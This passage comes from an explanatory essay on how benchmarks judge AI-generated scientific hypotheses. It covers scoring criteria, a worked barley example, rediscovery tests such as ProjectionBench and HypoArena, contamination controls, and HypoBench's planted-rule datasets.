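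Programs can look for such detail, but simple methods are easy to fool. When a proposal doesn't label its parts, the program in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (2026) searches for words that suggest a mechanism, a measurable variable and a test. The sentence "some mechanism involving temperature is at work, as an experiment may show" would probably pass all three checks.

Novelty depends on who the idea is new to. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, and distinguished ideas that are new to the person from ideas that are new in history. Her example in *Creativity in a Nutshell* is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden would call the child imaginative, unless an adult had been steering the conversation and supplying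 parts of the image.

Contamination and leakage are possible with models too. If a model reproduces a published finding without either, the idea was new to the model, which is evidence of ability. But a laboratory wants ideas that are new to everyone, so a judge has to compare the proposal with the literature and reject old ideas that have been rephrased.

Importance is how much settling the question would matter. *Mechanist* (2026), a system that proposes hypotheses about how AI models work, scores it as the scientific importance of the question plus the potential value of an answer. Importance is separate from probability. Suppose a safe idea has a 60% chance of being right and would be worth 1 unit if it were, while a wild idea has a 3% chance and would be worth 50. The wild idea has the higher expected value, 1.5 versus 0.6. But if the safe idea takes one month to test and the wild one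 takes two years, the safe idea has nearly ten times the expected value per month of testing. Nobody can measure such values precisely, so benchmarks mostly leave importance to a rater's opinion.

### Judging a set

The geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued in 1890 that researchers should consider several explanations at once, because people grow fond of a single one and stop looking for evidence against it. A model asked for five ideas should therefore give five different ones. *Mechanist* measures the breadth of a set of hypotheses because a system can produce individually strong hypotheses that cover only a narrow area.

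A hypothesis benchmark must at least measure whether hypotheses are distinct. Two hypotheses are distinct if some feasible result would count against one but not the other. "Street lamps postpone dusk" and "artificial light lengthens days" fail this test because the same experiments bear on both. Yet they share no words, so a program that compares words would rate them as different as possible. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* measures distance by counting words in this way, and acknowledges that the measure is shallow.

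A set has breadth if it also covers different kinds of cause. For the barley, these might be light, temperature, soil, insects and the way the farmer works the field. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also recommends mixing probable, modest ideas with improbable ones that would matter a great deal if true.

### Choosing what to test

Scientists already have more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists. Of these, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, cautions that the respondents came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

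The need to judge hypotheses before testing them varies by field. Computers can check a mathematical proof or a program at negligible cost, so a system can generate thousands of candidates and keep the ones that work. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. Stanford HAI adds that scientists are unlikely to pay for a test without some reason to expect a finding.

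In fields where laboratories can test only a few hypotheses, a benchmark has to measure whether a model can pick the best of its own proposals. Suppose one model writes 100 hypotheses, ten of them good, and ranks them no better than chance. Another writes 20, four of them good, and puts three of the good ones in its top five. A benchmark that counts good ideas would score the first model higher, ten to four. But a laboratory that can run only five experiments would get an average of 0.5 successes from the first model's top five and three from the second's.

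Gary Peltz's search at Stanford for drugs to treat liver scarring shows what good selection might look like. Peltz chose two existing drugs to test, and Co-Scientist chose three. In human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. The result is striking, but the sample is tiny. If two of the five drugs work, a random split would put both in Co-Scientist's group 30% of the time.

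Asking a model to score its own ideas may not be enough. *SciNets* (2026), a system that builds hypotheses by linking concepts across papers, had a model rate its own proposals for novelty, feasibility and testability on six questions. Every average fell between 0.78 and 0.91. Each covers the three best proposals for one question, so individual ratings may have varied more, but scores this close together give a laboratory little basis for choosing between proposals. Without extra guidance, Co-Scientist's own review scores were also nearly useless for telling correct biology hypotheses from incorrect ones.

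### Four explanations of the barley, scored

Suppose a model offers four explanations for the early barley beside the road. Everything here is invented, including the trials.

- Day length: the lamps lengthen the day that the plants sense. This is true, and textbooks have it.
- Aphids: the lamps let aphids feed until midnight, and damaged plants flower early. Nobody has proposed this before. A later trial keeps the aphids off with nets, and the barley still flowers eight days early.
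- Readiness: every plant has a hidden readiness to flower, which the roadside awakens in plants prepared to respond. This is new, but no result could contradict it, since a plant that fails to flower early was evidently not prepared.
- Warm nights: the extra half degree makes barley more sensitive to lamplight, so that warmth and light together do more than their separate effects added up. This is new, and plants grown in four chambers (lit, warmed, both and neither) can test it. The trial finds the effect, though smaller than the model predicted.

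A panel scores each from 0 to 1 after the trials. It gives the readiness idea 0.5 for correctness because nobody can tell.

| | Day length | Aphids | Readiness | Warm nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Correctness | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Testability | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Specificity | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Novelty | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Importance | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
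| Mean | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| All at least 0.5? | No | No | No | Yes |

Averaging the scores ranks the aphid hypothesis first, even though the trial refuted it. With six criteria, a zero on one lowers the total by at most a sixth of the maximum, and the aphid hypothesis easily makes that up with its novelty and detail. Multiplying the scores prevents this, because a single zero makes the product zero. Requiring a minimum score on every criterion also prevents it. Under either rule, only the warm-nights hypothesis remains.

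Both rules have drawbacks. One careless judge can change a product a lot. If somebody gives the warm-nights idea 0.2 for importance instead of 0.6, its mean falls only from 0.70 to 0.63, but its product falls by two thirds, from 0.11 to 0.04. A threshold can reject an idea that scores 0.49 and pass one that scores 0.51, and it can't rank the ideas that pass. A reasonable compromise is to set thresholds for grounding and testability, which every hypothesis needs, and then rank the hypotheses that pass.

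No formula helps if one of the scores is a guess. Before the trial with the nets, the panel might well have given the aphid idea 0.5 for correctness. It would then have passed the threshold and come first on both the mean (0.83) and the product (0.28).

The weighting also depends on who is asking. The day-length explanation scores zero on the product because it is already known, but a farmer who only wants to know why the edge of the field ripens early would prefer that answer.

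### Why the criteria conflict

Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* that a scientific idea needs both novelty and value, which includes being correct, plausible or useful, because novelty alone gives arbitrary ideas and value alone gives redundant ones. It is hard to achieve both. Giving a model related papers grounds its ideas and reduces fabrication, but relying heavily on those papers pulls the ideas towards familiar, incremental work. Google DeepMind describes the same tension in agents, where those tuned for caution drift towards what people already know and those tuned for originality go wrong more often.

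Each uncertain detail added to a hypothesis lowers the probability that it is correct. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the lamps bring barley forward at all. If they do, there is a 50% chance that it is by at least five days, and if that is also true, a 40% chance that the effect depends on warm nights. The probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18. A benchmark that scores only correctness therefore rewards the vaguest version of the claim. Popper instead urged scientists to make bold claims, because riskier claims are easier to test.

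Importance often conflicts with testability, because big claims tend to take longer and cost more to test. In his 1903 lecture, Peirce imagined a visitor who claimed to turn lead into gold, and replied that he hadn't time to make gold. The claim would have been very important, but Peirce thought it too improbable to be worth the money, time and thought needed to test it. Breadth can also conflict with average quality. A fifth explanation of a really different kind will often be weaker than a fifth variation on the best one, so writing variations can raise a model's average score.

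### What each kind of evidence can check

No single ground truth covers all of these criteria, mainly because a benchmark can confirm a hypothesis immediately only if the answer is already known, in which case the hypothesis is not new to the world. A new hypothesis has to wait for confirmation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes the strongest evaluation as one that records everything the machine contributed to an unresolved problem and then submits the hypothesis to independent experiment or proof. This tests both novelty and correctness, but it is slow and expensive, and it yields a handful of results where an exam yields thousands.

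Benchmark makers have therefore used five kinds of evidence, each of which covers only some of the criteria. "Partly" in the table means the evidence bears on the criterion but leaves much of it unmeasured.

| Criterion | Published paper | Planted mechanism | Later result | Scientists' ratings | Automatic novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Partly: the paper shows one well-grounded answer | Yes: a program can check the fit to the data | No | Yes | No |
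| Correctness | Partly: other true answers count as wrong | Yes, inside the artificial data | Yes, for ideas that somebody tested | Partly: a forecast | No |
| Testability | Partly: only for ideas that match the paper | Partly: the data allow a test by design | Partly: a completed test proves it | Yes | No |
| Specificity | Partly: against the paper's details | Yes: variables, direction and size | Partly: vague ideas are hard to score | Yes | No |
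| Novelty | No: the finding is already public | No | Partly: new only if nobody had proposed it earlier | Partly: limited by what raters have read | Partly: distance from older work |
| Importance | Partly: through the paper's influence | No | Partly: may take years to show | Partly: an opinion | No |
| Breadth and distinctness | No: one reference answer | Partly: if the makers plant several rules | No | Yes, if raters see the whole set | Partly: distance between proposals |
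| Picking one's own best | Partly: whether the match ranks first | Yes | Yes, if somebody also tests the rejected ideas | Partly: agreement with the raters | No |

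## Tests that hide a published hypothesis and ask for it back

In a rediscovery test, benchmark makers take a recent published paper, remove its conclusion, give a model some of the background, and compare the model's proposal with what the paper found. The paper's hypothesis has already been tested and has passed peer review, so they can use it as ground truth without paying for a laboratory or an expert panel.

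With the invented paper on roadside barley, test makers would delete the finding that light and warmth both make plants flower earlier, and ask why barley beside roads flowers early. The difficulty depends on what else the prompt includes. Given only the question, a model has to choose among dozens of possible causes. A prompt that also describes four growth chambers (lit, warmed, both and neither) reveals most of the hypothesis. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) used the more detailed kind of prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised the experiments in 52 PLOS Biology papers, leaving out the abstract, results and discussion, and models had to recover the hypothesis. The researchers treated this only as a baseline for a more open task. That seems right, because working out what an experiment was for is closer to reading comprehension than to discovery.

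### ProjectionBench

*ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) measures how much each extra piece of background helps. It uses 45 open-access articles that Springer Nature published in March 2026, fifteen for each of the search terms "bioactive materials", "mechanical materials" and "nanomaterials". GPT-5 read each article and extracted a topic of fewer than five words, a research question of fewer than ten, the experimental procedure, the main result and the null hypothesis, which is the claim that whatever the researchers changed made no difference.

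Each model then predicted the result three times, without access to the web. The first time it saw only the topic and the question. The second time it also saw the null hypothesis, and the third time the procedure as well. Every answer had to be a single sentence starting "This study finds".

GPT-5 also graded the answers. It split the published result into small claims, each linking one thing the experimenters varied to one thing they measured, and looked for matching claims in the model's sentence. It could also list up to three extra claims with no counterpart in the paper. It scored each pair of claims 1 if they agreed on the direction of an effect, −1 if they conflicted and 0 if they concerned different effects. It scored each pair in both orders, in case the order affected the score. Each extra claim received its average score against all of the paper's claims.

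Precision is then the sum of the positive scores divided by that sum plus the absolute values of the negative scores. Recall is the sum of the positive scores divided by the number of claims in the paper plus the number of extra claims with a positive average. Suppose the barley paper makes two claims, that light brings flowering forward and that warmth does too. A model answers that lamplight brings flowering forward, warm nights make no difference and road salt delays flowering. The light claim scores 1 and the warmth claim −1. The salt claim scores 0, so it affects neither measure. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.50. If the model had not mentioned warmth, its precision would have been 1 and its F1 0.67.

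This measure is more lenient toward unexpected ideas than ordinary precision, which would have counted the salt claim as an error. But the salt claim adds nothing to the score, and a model that proposed only that claim would score zero.

The average F1 scores across the 45 papers were:

| Model | Topic and question | With null hypothesis | With procedure too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
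| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Lew and colleagues emphasise that each newer model beat its predecessor and that GPT-5.4 reached 0.70 with almost no context. Scores had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.35 across papers, so each average has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05. GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5 in the first column is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

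Giving models the null hypothesis raised every model's score by 0.11 to 0.19, while the procedure changed scores by less than 0.02 in either direction. Lew and colleagues read this as diminishing returns from more detail. A simpler explanation is that the null hypothesis reveals the variables. If a model reads that treating a fibre with potash makes no difference to the strength of a plastic, it knows what the researchers varied and what they measured. Journals seldom publish null results, so the model only has to guess the direction of the effect. The second and third columns therefore measure how well models predict results, and only the first has much to do with proposing hypotheses.

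Even the first column lacks a baseline. Researchers tend to publish treatments that worked, so a program that always predicted "the new treatment improves the property" might score well. Lew and colleagues report no score for such a program, so 0.70 is as hard to interpret as an exam score without the guessing rate.

The grader compares answers loosely. One of the papers reports that a plastic composite made with plant fibres treated with a natural potash salt was significantly stiffer and more stable under heat than composites made with untreated fibres or with fibres treated with sodium hydroxide, the conventional method. Given all the context, GPT-5.4 predicted that the potash composite would perform comparably to or slightly better than the sodium hydroxide composites. It scored a perfect 1.0 because the grader checks the direction of an effect and not its size. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted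 that the two treatments would be comparable and still scored 0.8.

Some of the papers are also odd choices. The search for "mechanical materials" brought in a study of when to perform a tracheostomy on patients receiving mechanical ventilation. Judging by their titles, about seven of the fifteen bioactive papers are reviews. Reviews contain no experiment of their own, so GPT-5 had to construct a procedure and a null hypothesis for them. GPT-5.4 scored 0.84 on the bioactive papers when given only the topic and question, but 0.77 when also given the procedure. Lew and colleagues suggest that models know this area better. The reviews may also be part of the reason, because a review's main conclusion is often common knowledge in its field.

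Lew and colleagues tested their grader by having GPT-5 extract claims from larger and larger portions of each paper, and scores rose as the portions grew. This shows that the score follows overlap with the paper, but not that materials scientists would agree with the grades. GPT-5 extracted the answers, graded the replies and was also one of the models tested. Lew and colleagues plan to add judges from other model families.

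### Recovering an idea from its reading list

Earlier designs gave models the literature behind a paper instead of a question. IdeaBench (2024) gives the model the abstracts of the works a target paper cites, then ranks the model's ideas against the paper's own. *AI Idea Bench 2025* (2025) similarly paired 3,495 papers from eight AI conferences with the papers that inspired them. It compared four existing idea-generating systems, all running on the same version of GPT-4o so that they had the same knowledge cutoff.

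Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, built a stricter test of this type from 643 papers from a machine learning conference and five Nature journals. The model sees the titles and abstracts of works that the hidden paper cites and that came out before it. It then proposes five different hypotheses, and another model judges whether each one matches the hidden paper's idea.

The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, matched with 13.3% of its hypotheses on average across the six fields, and Qwen3.7-Max was last with 5.9%. ProjectionBench scores are much higher, but its models answer a stated question in one sentence and can earn partial credit. Reconstruction models must first work out what the question was, and the judge gives only a yes or no.

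The 13.3% is a share of individual hypotheses. On about 55% of the papers, at least one of the five proposals from the best model in each field matched. The best models' pooled match rate under the same judges was 14.6% per proposal, and five independent tries at that rate would give almost exactly the same result (1 − 0.854⁵ ≈ 0.55).

Chen and colleagues also combined the four best models. Each proposed five hypotheses, the models reviewed one another's proposals, and a tournament picked five winners from the twenty. The match rate rose to 36.0%, about 2.4 times the best single model's, but the share of papers with at least one match rose only from 55.1% to 57.1%. The tournament mostly produced more copies of a right answer on papers where a single model would already have found it. This would be of little use to a laboratory, which needs distinct ideas, but the match rate counts five versions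 of the same idea as five matches. The winning hypotheses were also about twice as long as the single models', which could have made matching easier. Chen and colleagues have not yet checked the judge's decisions against people's.

A bibliography can reveal a lot about a paper's hypothesis, because the authors compiled it when they already knew that hypothesis. The barley paper would cite work on day length and night temperature, and probably nothing on aphids. A model can use the recurring subjects to narrow the possibilities considerably without any insight into barley.

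### Picking the real hypothesis out of sixteen

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a good hypothesis, which ought to be easier than inventing one. It uses 1,323 papers in 12 disciplines from ResearchBench, a benchmark about finding the inspirations behind a paper. For each paper, a model sees the background, the research question and sixteen hypotheses, of which one is the hypothesis the scientists pursued and the other fifteen are plausible but wrong. Random guessing would put the real one first 6.25% of the time.

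GPT-5 ranked the published hypothesis first for 16.6% of the papers and in its top five for 41.7%, compared with 31.25% by chance for the top five. Its first-place rate was lowest in earth science, at 4.6%, and highest in energy science, at 24.6%, but each discipline had only about 110 papers.

The researchers then tried a method that doesn't ask the model for an opinion. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, so it is possible to measure how surprising it finds a hypothesis that follows a given background:

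surprise = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here n is the number of word pieces in the hypothesis, and each p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. The least surprising of the sixteen hypotheses counts as the model's pick. With this method, seven open models, all much smaller than GPT-5, picked the real hypothesis 33.1% of the time on average. The best single result, 53.1%, came from Llama 3.2 1B with a variant that uses the model's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. Rajwal and colleagues regard that figure as an upper bound because they selected it after seeing the results, as the highest of fourteen combinations.

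They also report that GPT-5 ranked the real hypothesis above a rival in only 37.4% of pairs, which they describe as worse than random ordering. That comparison is unfair because the prompt asked for only five of the sixteen hypotheses, and the scoring put the real one last whenever GPT-5 left it out. Picking five at random would score 27% under the same rule.

Memory is unlikely to explain the small models' success, since the two Llama models' training data ends in December 2023 and the papers date from 2024 or later. Style is a more plausible explanation. Experts wrote the real hypotheses, which may read more naturally than the fifteen alternatives, and a measure of surprise would pick that up. Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule this out. The prompt may help explain GPT-5's poor result. It asked for the most plausible hypotheses, but scientists choose what to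 pursue partly because it is new, so a safer alternative may have been more plausible. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, so its result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### What the model may already know

Choosing papers from after a model's knowledge cutoff protects against contamination only for a while. According to *FlowSearch* (2025), the papers in AI Idea Bench all date from after October 10, 2023, which was reasonable for GPT-4o. By the summer of 2026, the earliest cutoff among the seven models that Chen and colleagues tested was January 2025, so nearly all of the benchmark's papers could now be in the models' training data.

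Cutoffs are also uncertain because developers don't always publish them. Chen and colleagues had to infer some by subtracting 116 days from a model's release date. They estimated that the share of the 643 papers made public before a model's cutoff ranged from 5.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 63.3% for Kimi K3. They therefore repeated their analysis on the 236 papers that first became public after March 22, 2026, the latest estimated cutoff. On these papers, 31.1% of the combined system's hypotheses still matched the published ones, compared with 12.4% for the best single model.

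All seven models did better on the older papers, by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and the combined system did better by 8.5 points. Memory could explain this, but so could the different mix of fields in the two groups. The result on the newer papers shows that memory can't have produced most of the matches, but it doesn't show how much memory added to the rest.

Leakage of the hidden hypothesis needs separate controls. Chen and colleagues remove every cited work that has no date, hide journal names, and give all systems the same reading list. Lew and colleagues keep models offline. HypoArena, a benchmark from July 2026, has one model rewrite the background while another checks it for clues to the answer. If the second model finds any, the first rewrites the background again.

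Such checks catch a sentence that states the conclusion but are less likely to catch a background slanted toward it. A writer who knows that the answer is light and warmth may describe the lamps and the mild nights in detail and mention the tractors only once. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced HypoArena, reports that experts examined 60 cases and passed 92% of them. The experts judged whether the background was informative and left room for several explanations, which bears only indirectly on slant. Only the checking model tested specifically for leaks.

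*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that prompting a model to behave as though its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later, especially when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model told to ignore relativity still has information about which of the puzzles of 1905 turned out to matter.

### A model that stops in 1911

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a more radical control at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that success would amount to artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

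General relativity has advantages as a rediscovery test. The answer can't be in the training data if that data ends before the theory was published. Physicists have tested the theory for a century, so it is known to be good, and it was not an obvious next step. But it is a single case with a famous answer, and a model might fail the test for reasons unrelated to its imagination.

Independent researchers have tried smaller versions. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, describes two of them. In one, Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that later led Einstein to general relativity. The model once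 proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like old physics without connecting the phenomena. The failures are more significant because the thought experiment was a large hint.

Nick Levine and colleagues set a 1930 cutoff for the training text of their 13-billion-parameter model, Talkie. It learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. The team extracted the text from scanned paper with older character-recognition software because, as *Time Machine Experiments* explains, a modern AI reader may insert present-day facts into a historical page. Talkie still sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Later text can get into the training data because dates in historical collections are often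 wrong, and a new edition of an old book may carry a later preface.

One way to check a model's date limit is to compare how well it predicts text from before and after that date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures this in bits per byte, the average amount of information needed, given the model's predictions, to reconstruct each byte of a text (roughly one character). Fewer bits mean better predictions. Talkie needs 1.14 bits per byte on text from before 1930 and 1.61 on later text, a ratio of 1.41. The ratio is 1.30 for TypewriterLM, which stops at 1913, and 1.19 for TimeCapsuleLLM, which stops at 1875. Every model in the comparison predicts later text less well, as expected. But a low ratio may come either from leaked later text or from a weak model that predicts everything badly. A few leaked facts could also spoil a test while barely changing an average over millions of bytes.

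The larger obstacle is the amount of training data. Far less text survives from before 1911 than the leading models of 2026 learned from, so a model trained only on that text will be much less capable. A failure to find general relativity would be far less informative than a success, because nobody could tell whether language models lack the required kind of reasoning or this one had too little training data.

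### When another answer is also right

Date limits don't help a model whose idea may be right but isn't in the paper, such as the one that proposed road salt for the barley. In HypoArena, Zhong and colleagues address this problem by using the published hypothesis as one competitor among several instead of as the answer key, though they still start from finished documents.

HypoArena has 988 cases. Of these, 625 come from research papers in biomedicine, machine learning and social science, and the other 363 come from company accounts, reports on computer failures and US accident investigations. For each case, GPT-5.4 rewrote the source as a background of about 3,000 tokens, leaving out the conclusions, the hypothesis and any statement of cause. In the science cases, the model under test proposes one hypothesis and a plan for testing it. In the other cases, it may propose any number of explanations.

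A judge model, Seed-2.0-Pro, then compares two competitors' submissions on the same case. It checks whether each hypothesis fits the background, goes beyond restating it, and has good supporting evidence. When competitors may submit several explanations, it also assesses their breadth, how distinct they are, and how useful they would be to an investigator. It picks one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" through a tie to "significantly worse", then repeats the comparison with the order of the submissions reversed.

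Zhong and colleagues turn these verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model. Bradley and Terry's part gives each competitor a strength and assumes that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Davidson added ties in 1970. If competitor A has strength *a* and competitor B has strength *b*, then

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + θ√(ab))

P(tie) = θ√(ab) / (a + b + θ√(ab))

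where θ is a number that grows with how often competitors tie. Suppose that A and B meet ten times, and A wins six, loses two and ties two. The ratio of strengths that fits best is 6/2, so we can set *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. The best θ is 2/√(6 × 2), or 0.58. Putting these back into the formula gives a total of 3 + 1 + 0.58 × √3 = 5, hence 60% wins for A and 20% ties, as observed.

With a third competitor, the model can also predict results for pairs that have never met. Suppose A and C are such a pair. If B has also beaten C three times as often as it lost to C, C has strength 1/3, one ninth of A's. The formula then predicts that A would beat C in 77% of matches and tie in 15%. Competitors therefore don't all have to face each other on every case. Ratings in such tables are usually logarithms of strength. On the chess scale, a strength ratio of three equals a difference of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or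 191 points.

The scores of the 15 models and the reference (the hypothesis from the source document) spanned more than 360 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 1654, Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1653 and GPT-5.4 third with 1631. Kimi K2.5 was last with 1290.

### Why not just give marks

Zhong and colleagues also had the judge mark each submission from 1 to 5 on the same criteria. In the science cases, between 95% and 98% of the marks were 4.0 or higher, and the average marks of all entries fell between 4.00 and 4.85. A judge with no right answer to compare against seems to avoid low marks, though it readily chooses between two proposals.

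Zhong and colleagues put the arena's spread at 430 to 725 times that of the marks. That ratio means little, since rating points and marks are different units and rescaling the marks would change it. Bunching in the marks matters only if the small differences between them are unreliable or if good entries have hit the ceiling, and there clearly is a ceiling effect. Of 31 combinations of model and method, 28 ranked differently under the marks than in the arena. That alone doesn't show which ranking is better.

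The best evidence for the arena comes from experts. In 1,500 comparisons covering biomedicine, finance and social science, their ranking of the models agreed closely with the judge's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Sixteen models make 120 pairs, so a tau of 0.90 means the rankings disagree on about six.

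The experts and the judge agreed much less in biomedicine, where tau was 0.53 and their rankings disagreed on about 28 pairs of models. Tau was 0.97 in finance and 0.85 in social science. They had the same top three in biomedicine, but the experts ranked Qwen-3.6-Plus sixth and the judge ranked it fifteenth. In their main text, Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to "interdisciplinary noise", but in their appendix they leave the cause open. The experts may have made too few comparisons. Their win rates in biomedicine include 90.9%, 81.8% and 5.9%, which look like 10 of 11, 9 of 11 and 1 of 17. With so few matches per model, luck alone would change the order of the middle ranks. Alternatively, the judge may be bad at biology. Until someone collects more comparisons, biologists have little reason to rely on its ranking below the top few models.

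A second judge model, MiMo-v2-Pro, produced nearly the same leaderboard as the first, but the two agreed on only about 66% of individual matches. The arena is therefore good for ranking models, because it averages over hundreds of cases, but much less useful for deciding which of two particular hypotheses to test.

### The scientists in fourth place

The reference finished fourth of the sixteen entries, behind the two Claude models and GPT-5.4. This may mean that the leading models now propose hypotheses at least as good as the ones scientists had before their experiments. That would fit what the arena tests, because a model that reads a background carefully and writes a sharp, well-supported explanation does what a scientist does at that stage. The reference's rating was also 47 points higher on machine learning papers that a leading conference had accepted than on those it had rejected,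 so the judge's preferences seem to follow quality to some extent.

Alternatively, the judge may reward something other than good science. The arena does not score whether a hypothesis is correct, and an LLM judge may favour machine-written hypotheses. Comparing hypotheses using only the background may also be unfair to the scientists. GPT-5.4 removed whatever pointed to their hypothesis and widened the background beyond the paper's concerns, so their idea may look less well supported than it was in the laboratory.

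The reference's fourth place also depends on the field, the judge and the scoring method. It is an average over six fields, and the reference does best in the three that aren't science, including second place in accident investigation. It ranks sixth in both biomedicine and machine learning, and ninth in social science. The second judge ranks it seventh overall. When the first judge gives marks instead of comparing pairs, the reference comes first among the 31 combinations.

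The reference is also not quite the scientists' own hypothesis. GPT-5.4 wrote it from the finished paper, sometimes by merging several smaller hypotheses and sometimes by inferring one that the scientists had never stated. This weakens the second reading a little, because both texts the judge compared were machine-written. It also weakens the first reading, since the models may have beaten a clumsy summary.

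The agreement with experts can't settle the matter, because the experts ranked sixteen models but not the reference. Specialists would have to compare the reference with the models' hypotheses without knowing which was which, and even then they would only be judging how promising each idea looked. The models' hypotheses that differ from the published ones are still untested, and some of them may be correct.

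## Tests on data with a planted mechanism

When a model proposes that road salt made the barley flower early, a rediscovery test can't show whether the idea is wrong or the paper's author never tested it. Benchmark makers can remove this doubt by simulating the data. A programmer could generate 10,000 barley plots in which lamplight and warm nights make the barley flower earlier, while salt varies from plot to plot and has no effect. A model that attributes early flowering in those plots to salt is wrong, even if salt does make real barley flower early.

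A planted mechanism is a rule that a test's makers build into generated data and hide from the model. No paper reports the rule, so a model can't have memorised it. The makers can also gradually raise the difficulty, such as by adding measurement errors or irrelevant columns, and see where a model starts to fail. They can't do that with a published finding. The drawback is that a rule written for a test is usually simpler than the real processes in, say, a field of barley.

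### HypoBench: rules hidden in text

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 194 datasets, most of them artificial. In one group of tasks, a model reads short descriptions of college applicants, sees who got in, and has to work out why. The planted rule might be to admit every applicant with an A in mathematics and at least one publication, and nobody else. In other tasks, the model has to work out how invented tweets reveal a person's vote, or how customers' appearance predicts which shoes they buy.

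A small formula decides each outcome. It is either a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get a probability, or a decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions. The tested model is given prose instead of a table, so it has to identify a relevant feature, such as publications, before it can work out how that feature affects the outcome. Liu and colleagues can vary how many features matter, how many of them interact, how many irrelevant ones appear, how often a random error flips the outcome, and whether the text states a feature or only hints at it.

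Their main score for the artificial data is the hypothesis discovery rate:

discovery rate = (share of planted features found) × (average correctness of the relationships claimed for them)

An LLM judge, GPT-4o, rates each relationship from 0 to 1. Suppose admission depends on mathematics grades, publications and whether a parent attended the college. A model finds the first two, describes the effect of grades exactly (1.0) and gets the effect of publications half right (0.5). Its discovery rate is 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.50. Wrong extra hypotheses don't lower the score, so a model could do well by listing every feature in the data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures only recall.

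They also checked the judge against two people on 100 pairs of hypotheses. The judge agreed with the people 89% of the time on whether a feature matched, close to the 92% agreement between the two people. It was weaker on relationships, where it came within one point of the people on a five-point scale 78% of the time, while the two people came within one point of each other 97% of the time.

The best of four models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, recovered 93.8% of the truth when the data were clean and had one planted feature. Rules that combined two features were no harder, and two models did better on them than on single features. But when three or four features interacted, the best model recovered only 38.8%. Flipping outcomes at random or adding irrelevant features also reduced DeepSeek's recovery to about 40%.

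The drop is large enough to believe, but small differences between models are unreliable. The scores for simple rules (75.0%, 81.3%, 87.5%, 93.8% and 100%) are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each averages a small number of trials. The models are from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o3, which was stronger, averaged 52% on a subset of the artificial datasets.

Models can't memorise planted rules, but they can still guess them. Liu and colleagues asked four models for hypotheses before showing them any data, and all four recovered more than half of the simplest planted rules about admissions and shoes, but less than a fifth of the rules about votes and personality. Liu and colleagues then reversed the admission rules, so that an F in mathematics got a student in. Three of the four models still found the simplest reversed rules in the data, but the average discovery rate fell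 below 15% on more complex ones. Reversing a rule is an easy way to test whether a model relies on the evidence or its expectations, and the makers of other planted benchmarks could do it too.

HypoBench also has seven real tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, where nobody knows the true rule. Liu and colleagues therefore score hypotheses on these tasks by how useful they are, giving them to a model and asking it to classify new examples. The model Qwen got 78.0% right with hypotheses from the best method and 60.1% with no hypotheses.

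### DiscoveryBench: context, variables and relationship

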